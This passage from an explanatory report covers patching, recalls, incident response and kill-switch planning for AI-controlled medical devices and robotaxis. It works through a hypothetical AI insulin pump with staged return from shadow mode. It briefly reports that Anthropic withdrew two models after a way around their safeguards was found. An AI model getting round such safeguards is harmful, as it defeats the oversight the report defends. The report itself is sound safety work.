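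SI-2 requires organisations to test updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them, and to install security updates within a period they set themselves. It is the only rule in the table with an installation deadline, though a hospital could set that deadline at a year. A contract could instead set a 14-day deadline for any flaw that can change the dose.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

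Three recent studies used FDA records to examine recalls of these devices. FDA counts corrections as well as removals as recalls, so a recall may be a software update. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) classified the causes of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined their timing and whether makers had reported clinical tests. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added reports of problems from users and from European regulators.

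| Study | Sample | Recalls | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 devices | 162 recalls | Software design caused 42%, compared with 7% for other devices cleared by the same route |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 devices | 182 recalls of 60 devices | 43% began within a year of clearance |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 devices | 43 devices recalled | Half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation |

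All three teams started from FDA's list of AI devices, so their samples overlap heavily and the studies don't independently confirm one another. Two of the studies, by Lee and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues, measured how many devices makers recalled and how soon. Both found that recalls were uncommon and often came early.

Lee and colleagues also found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when they collected the data in November 2024, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. This fits the long tail in the exposure calculation, but the evidence is indirect because some recalls had only just begun, and a recall can stay open after most devices have been repaired. The study also left out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, which may include many of the quickest repairs.

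In the sample that Ren and colleagues studied, makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, as the example pump does, but only 2.1% of standalone software. The study's other results are less certain. Devices with reported usage problems had an estimated 3.3 times the hazard (rate) of recall, but the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71. For devices with no information about a clinical study, the estimate was 1.39 times, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference, although the paper's summary presents missing information as increasing the likelihood of recall.

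### Speed against validation

The argument for releasing a fix quickly is that every day of testing leaves 10,000 patients exposed to a flaw that the maker already knows how to fix. Attackers may also find the flaw, and AI tools could help them find it sooner. The argument for validating the fix first is that a bad update carries the maker's signature and harms patients even if no one attacks the device, whereas the original flaw has to be exploited.

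The recall records give the second argument only limited support. Chen and colleagues attributed 7 of the 162 recalls to software changes or poor control over them, compared with 68 to the original software design. But 37 recalls were still under investigation, and nobody knows how many updates the makers released. If they released very few, 7 recalls would be a bad record. The low number could also result from the careful testing that advocates of faster fixes want to shorten.

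A rough calculation is more useful than a general rule for deciding how long to test a fix. Let *N* be the number of devices, *r* the daily chance that the flaw harms someone on one device, and *v* the extra days of testing. The delay leads to *Nrv* expected injuries. The extra testing is worthwhile if it prevents more injuries than that from a bad update.

Suppose *r* is one in a million and the maker is considering ten more days of testing. The delay would cause 0.1 expected injuries. If the testing cuts the chance of an update that would injure 20 patients from 2% to 1%, it prevents 0.2 expected injuries, so the maker should keep testing. If attackers begin using the flaw and *r* rises a hundredfold, the delay would cause 10 expected injuries, so the maker should release the repair at once. Interim protection that blocks 80% of attacks would reduce the 10 to 2, but that is still more than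 the 0.2 that testing prevents, so the maker should still release immediately.

The maker won't know *r* precisely, but it often doesn't need to. In this example, the decision changes only if *r* exceeds two in a million.

### The 2017 pacemaker update

Doctors and patients faced this choice in August 2017, when FDA approved new firmware (built-in software) to fix security flaws in about 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical. Someone nearby with the right radio equipment could have used the flaws to change the pacing or drain the battery. FDA knew of no patient harmed this way.

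The update took about three minutes and required a visit to a clinic. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute, which the designers had provided as a safe state. FDA's notice reported that in the maker's earlier updates, about 0.023% of devices had lost their settings and 0.003% had stopped working completely. At those rates, if all 465,000 patients had the update, about 107 devices would lose their settings and 14 would stop working completely.

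On those figures, the risk of complete failure was about 1 in 33,000. A failed update would do less harm than an attack, because it would happen in a clinic, where staff can pace the heart by other means, whereas an attack could happen anywhere. The update could therefore be worthwhile even for a patient whose lifetime risk of attack was somewhat below 1 in 33,000, though nobody could estimate that risk so precisely. For patients who depend on their pacemaker, the FDA advised considering the update at a place with temporary pacing and a replacement device at hand. With that precaution, updating seems the better choice for most patients, though someone whose pacemaker was due for replacement soon had less to gain.

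### Devices that nobody can patch

Some devices can't receive updates or have too little memory for them, and some stay in use after their maker has closed. These devices can account for most of the exposure. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 pumps are an older model that can't receive the repair, and hospitals keep them for another five years. Those pumps would add more than 900,000 device-days of exposure, as much as the whole fleet in the original calculation.

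The usual advice is to protect the device's surroundings, as in the headline of Zorz's hospital-security interview. In FedTech's *FDA Tightens Its Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, whose members share information about threats to healthcare, says hospitals are separating old devices from the rest of the network, watching for unexpected traffic, and deleting data that the devices don't need. He considers planned replacement the lasting solution.

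These measures help protect against stolen data and spreading malware, but they help less with a device that can injure someone. Separating the old pumps from the network wouldn't stop an attacker within radio range, and deleting data doesn't limit the dose. The hospital should therefore judge old devices by whether the override would still protect the patient during an attack, which is also how the maker ranks flaws.

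If it would, the hospital can keep the pump until a set removal date. If it wouldn't, for example because the only stop is a touchscreen button, the hospital should retire that pump first. A middle course may be to physically disable an old pump's radio. The pump then can't run the AI, but it can still deliver a fixed rate if the hospital first confirms that nobody has altered its software.

Buyers can avoid part of the problem by asking how long the maker will supply repairs. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will generally require makers of the products it covers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Many industrial machines run much longer than five years, so a factory should negotiate a longer period before it buys.

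Replacement is hardest for implants, because it requires surgery. In 2017 the FDA recommended against precautionary removal of the affected pacemakers. Patients who declined the update kept the flaw, but surgery would have exposed them to a definite risk to avoid a possible attack.

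## Running without the AI and returning it to service

Suppose the override has worked. The nurse has stopped the example pump, done a finger-prick test and started the prescribed fixed rate. The patient is out of immediate danger, but nobody knows why the controller asked for too much insulin, or whether the ward's other 19 pumps will do the same. The remaining work has a sensible order:

1. Stabilise the patients.
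2. Check whether other devices are affected.
3. Preserve the logs and record which model version was running.
4. Decide whether the cause was a malfunction or a compromise.
5. Restore a known good state.
6. Return the AI to service in stages.

Hospitals can borrow part of this from existing plans for cyberattacks. MITRE's *Medical Device Cybersecurity Regional Incident Preparedness and Response Playbook* (2018), prepared under contract with FDA, is a framework for handling attacks on medical devices. Digital Watch's *The US FDA published a medical playbook to assist organizations* lists the framework's stages as preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication, and recovery. At the bedside, containment has to come before analysis, because a nurse can't leave an insulin pump running while waiting for an explanation.

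The ward also doesn't know yet whether there was an attack. CISA advises industrial operators to include steps in their incident plans for both malicious activity against the AI and failure of the AI. It reasons that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail. For the pump, both sets of steps should begin the same way, since the nurse can't tell at 03:00 which one applies.

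### The first hour

Stopping the device can leave people needing urgent help. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stalled in Wuhan, stranding passengers and disrupting traffic, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The urgent work then is to get passengers out safely and clear the road. When a patient on a ward has received too much insulin, the urgent work is to repeat the blood test, because the surplus insulin is still acting.

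The search for other affected pumps should start with those that share a sensor batch, software version or recent update with the first. This requires an up-to-date inventory. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health, in Virginia, used to track its AI features in spreadsheets. It has about 70 in use and adds 12 or more a month, so a month-old list would be missing at least a dozen.

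Perez points out that cutting the power may corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what happened. The pump's stop button avoids this because it cuts power only to the motor. Staff should leave the processors on, since the only traces of an attack may be in memory that is erased when the power goes off. They should also disconnect the pump from the network and put it in a bag that blocks radio signals. The patient gets a spare pump with its controller disabled, or injections if the ward suspects an attack.

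The ward should keep:

- the copy of the log that the AI's processor can't rewrite, with a note of how far the pump's clock is from the correct time
- the version numbers and hashes of the program and the model
- the dose cap, the patient's recorded weight and the other settings
- the glucose sensor itself
- the finger-prick results, with times, and a photograph of the pump's screen

The photograph takes a few seconds, and engineers can later compare it with the record of what the motor did.

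### How long the ward can manage without the AI

Until engineers know more, all 20 pumps should run at their fixed rates, and nurses should check each patient every hour. At 5 minutes a check, this takes 100 nurse-minutes an hour, or about 1.7 extra nurses. (These figures are illustrative, like all the pump figures.) A ward that tests every patient every two hours, as suggested earlier, already does half of this work.

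The figure of 1.7 assumes that nurses do nothing but checks and never take a break. If each nurse can spend 45 minutes of every hour on checks, the ward needs 2.2 nurses at all times. That is 373 hours of work a week, which requires more than nine full-time nurses.

At the fixed rate of 0.8 units of insulin an hour, a patient whose need drops to 0.6 units has a fall in glucose of only 0.4 mmol/L an hour. After the first few hours, the ward could therefore keep hourly checks for the five patients most at risk of low glucose and test the others every two hours.

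| Schedule | Nurse-minutes an hour | Test strips a day | How long 2,000 strips last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 patients every hour | 100 | 480 | 4 days |
| 5 patients every hour, 15 every two hours | 63 | 300 | 7 days |
| All 20 patients every two hours | 50 | 240 | 8 days |

The fallback lasts only until the scarcest resource runs out, and a repair can take much longer than a week. Fixing the sensor-message flaw took 30 days, and installing the fix took another 60 on average. A note on medical-device cybersecurity from the law firm Day Pitney mentions downtimes of days, weeks or months. A ward that expects a long wait should order strips on the first day and consider admitting fewer patients who need a pump.

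Staffing becomes much harder if the maker tells all 500 wards to switch off their controllers at once. The wards would need about 830 extra nurses on duty at all times, and many hospitals would call the same agencies. Each hospital's plan may look adequate on its own, but the plans can all fail together because they rely on the same agency staff, which is a source of common-cause failure. Team8's *Healthcare Cyber Resilience* (2026), a report from an investment firm, argues that healthcare has largely assumed that failures will be rare and that staff can go back to working manually, and that this assumption is becoming less true every year.

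Nurses also need information to work by hand, including each patient's prescribed fixed rate. Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* describes an isolated, read-only copy of the records that clinicians can open when the main system or the hospital network is down. For the pumps, a sheet of fixed rates printed at the start of each shift would be enough.

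The ward can test its plan before the AI fails. Team8 reports that the payments company Visa holds regular "disaster days", when it deliberately breaks systems to test recovery. The ward could run five pumps at their fixed rates for one shift and count the hourly checks that staff miss. This would also give nurses practice at a skill they otherwise lose.

### Hospital plans for switching AI off

*The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that some US health systems now design an AI tool's kill switch before they launch the tool. UCHealth, in Colorado, uses AI agents for documentation, scheduling and billing. Its safeguards include an immediate kill switch, full audit logs and no access to medical orders, according to a Becker's article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

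These cases are relatively easy. If UCHealth switches off a scheduling agent, staff have more paperwork, but no patient loses a treatment. A pump needs a tested fallback as well as an off switch. Corporate Compliance Insights, writing about banks, calls a kill switch without a tested fallback "an operational vulnerability rather than a genuine safety control", and that applies even more to a device that keeps someone alive.

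Plans can also become outdated. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that hospitals examine AI tools thoroughly before launch but are weaker at establishing who checks them 18 months later. By then, the person with authority to stop the tool may have left.

Censinet, a vendor, suggests four questions for a health system: how staff will know that a tool is failing, who can stop it, what manual work starts right away, and what must happen before the tool returns to use. Published accounts of kill switches mostly cover who can stop the tool. The conditions for its return deserve as much attention, because otherwise staff have to invent them while the fallback is running out.

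A hospital may also lose a tool without choosing to. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* advises organisations to plan for suddenly losing access to a model, since bills in the US Congress would require developers to shut down dangerous systems. The example pump runs its controller on its own processor, so a remote shutdown would not affect it. A pump that relied on a remote model would have to switch to its fixed rate without warning.

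### Malfunction or compromise

Restarting the pump is tempting because it often seems to work. What it actually does depends on the cause:

- If a program has crashed, a restart clears the fault, at least until the same conditions recur.
- If the sensor has drifted, the controller resumes the same wrong doses.
- If an attacker's code exists only in memory, a restart removes it, along with the evidence. The flaw is still there, so the attacker can send the same message again.
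- If the attacker has changed the stored files, a restart hands the pump back to them.

Engineers can narrow down the cause by feeding the recorded glucose readings into a clean copy of the same controller version. This controller always gives the same rate for the same readings, so the copy should request the same doses as the pump did. If it doesn't, tampering or damage had changed something in the pump.

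If the doses match, the cause lies in the readings or in the model itself. The engineers then put the sensor in a solution with a glucose level of 6 mmol/L. A reading of 12 means the sensor is faulty. A reading of 6 suggests that the sensor's fault was temporary or that something, possibly an attacker, altered the readings on their way to the controller. The engineers also compare the original readings with the finger-prick results. If they agree, the readings were right and the error came from the model.

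Other evidence is quicker to collect but easier to misread:

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A file's hash doesn't match the signed value | Compromise | Damaged memory also changes the hash |
| The screen and the motor record disagree | Compromise | A frozen screen looks the same |
| Nobody can account for a login or command | Compromise | A technician may have forgotten to record a visit |
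| A new sensor cures the problem | Malfunction | An attacker may simply have paused |
| Many pumps fail within minutes of each other | An attack or a bad update | Neither is more likely until someone checks the update times |

While the cause is unclear, the ward should act as if the pump were compromised. Let *q* be the probability of a compromise, *H* the expected injuries if staff restart a ward that is under attack, and *C* the expected injuries from running by hand while engineers investigate. Staying on the fallback is better as long as

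*qH* > *C*.

Suppose an attack on all 20 pumps would injure 2 patients, as in the earlier example, and a few more days of manual running would cause 0.01 expected injuries. The ward should then keep the controllers off unless the probability of a compromise is below 0.5%. If one unexplained fault in 100 is an attack, the probability starts at 1%, which is above that limit. If a hash check run on a processor that the attacker doesn't control catches nine attacks in ten, a matching hash would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. If the check catches only half, the probability is still about 0.5%, and the ward should wait for the sensor test.

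Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the threshold is so low that believing the problem was probably just a glitch is not a good enough reason to restart.

### Restoring a known good state

After a confirmed sensor fault, replacing the sensor and checking the new one against a finger-prick test may be enough. After a compromise, engineers have to reinstall the software from signed files, using a computer that the attacker could not have reached, and replace every key and password stored on the pump. If the second processor may also be compromised, they can't trust the hashes it reports and should read its memory directly or replace the circuit board.

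An attacker could raise the dose cap or change a patient's recorded weight without altering any program files, so staff should check the settings against the original prescription as well as checking the software. They should also check the dates of the backups, because if the attacker got in three weeks ago and the hospital keeps two weeks of backups, none is known to be clean.

The last good version also contains the flaw that let the attacker in. Before the pump goes back to a patient with its AI running, it needs a fix for that flaw or an interim measure that blocks the same attack.

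### Conditions for switching the AI back on

CISA's section on failsafe mechanisms explains how to leave AI control but not when to return to it. The following conditions would be reasonable for the pump:

1. Engineers have found the cause or bounded it. A cause is bounded if they can't explain the fault but can show where it occurs. For example, if only sensors more than seven days old have drifted, the ward can replace them every five days.
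2. The repair has passed its tests, including a replay of the original incident.
3. The monitor now catches this fault in time. If it missed the drifted sensor, it could raise an alarm whenever a finger-prick test differs from the sensor by more than 2 mmol/L.
4. The AI has run without control of the pump.
5. It has then controlled a few pumps without trouble.
6. A named person has approved each stage, and there is a written condition for stopping again.

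In the fourth step, often called *shadow mode*, the controller receives live readings and proposes rates, but the second processor ignores those rates. UCHealth introduces its agents in a similar way, and they "earn" autonomy only after proving accurate. The same approach suits an AI returning after a failure. CISA recommends testing AI away from production systems first, on increasingly realistic equipment, so the repaired controller should have passed its tests on simulated patients before it enters shadow mode.

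The table shows why the stages are worth the delay. It assumes that the repaired controller still orders one dangerous dose per 100 pump-days.

| Stage | Pumps and time | Dangerous doses expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow mode | 20 pumps for 7 days | 1.4 proposed, none delivered |
| A few pumps, with a nurse nearby | 4 pumps for 5 days | 0.2 |
| One ward | 20 pumps for 7 days | 1.4 |
| Ten wards | 200 pumps for 7 days | 14 |
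| Whole fleet | 10,000 pumps, first day only | 100 |

Shadow mode has about a 76% chance of exposing this fault before it affects anyone. If it doesn't, the later stages will probably reveal it after one or two dangerous doses, provided that staff stop the rollout at the first one. Returning the AI to the whole fleet at once could cause about 100 dangerous doses on the first day.

In shadow mode, the controller's proposals don't affect the patient. If it proposes too much insulin, the dose isn't delivered and glucose doesn't fall, so the test can't show whether the controller would have corrected itself or made things worse. This is another reason to use simulated patients first and to start real control with only a few pumps.

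The rule for stopping the AI again needs as much care as the rule for restarting it. It is better to stop after any dangerous dose confirmed by a finger-prick test, any mismatched hash, or any mismatch between what the screen shows and what the motor does than to stop whenever any pump switches to its fixed rate. With the fixed-rate rule, the monitor's false flags alone would give a ward with no real fault more than a one-in-three chance of stopping within the first week, and staff would soon learn to ignore the rule.

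Corporate Compliance Insights warns that decisions stall when a committee shares the responsibility, and that someone needs the authority before an incident begins. For the pump, a senior doctor could decide for the ward, and the manufacturer's head of safety could decide for the fleet. Either should be able to stop the AI without the other's approval, but restarting it should require both to agree. Neither should be the person who has to find the extra nurses, because that person has the strongest reason to restart early.

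Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Under the EU AI Act, for example, an organisation that suspends a risky system must notify others, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. A few partial rules cover evidence. China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require providers to keep the relevant records when they stop a service over a major security threat. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States would require developers to preserve the model and its operating data.

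He contrasts this with the return of the two Anthropic models that the company withdrew in June 2026. Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter to block the known way around the safeguards. That was roughly the right order, although a cloud service is much easier to return in stages than 10,000 pumps.

### Two suspended robotaxi fleets

Perez's survey leaves out vehicle law, where regulators do sometimes set conditions for returning a system to service. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that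 were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

The ban lasts until Waymo can show the DMV that it has fixed the underlying problems through "effective corrective actions". The DMV says that similar incidents had already happened on 18 May, and Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) adds that the ban followed a June recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles. Because the problem recurred, the regulator needs evidence that the cars now stay out of construction zones, not just proof that Waymo has installed new software.

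Waymo went further than the order required and suspended freeway rides in every market. It kept its service on city streets and continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. This is a sensible partial fallback because it removes the AI from the conditions in which it failed and puts a person in the car while engineers collect evidence. But the published condition for ending the ban is vague. It doesn't specify a number of miles, an acceptable error rate or a list of tests, so an outsider can't predict when the ban should end or judge whether it ended too soon.

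The public knows even less about the return to service in Wuhan. The authorities suspended Baidu's service there and stopped issuing new robotaxi licences nationwide. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that an industry-wide review ended in late June and that licensing gradually resumed. Since early July, residents have posted videos of Baidu's cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside. Police said a system fault probably caused the outage, but neither Baidu nor the government has published the details. Regulators may have seen convincing evidence that the fault was repaired, but passengers, and other companies whose cars might share it, cannot check.
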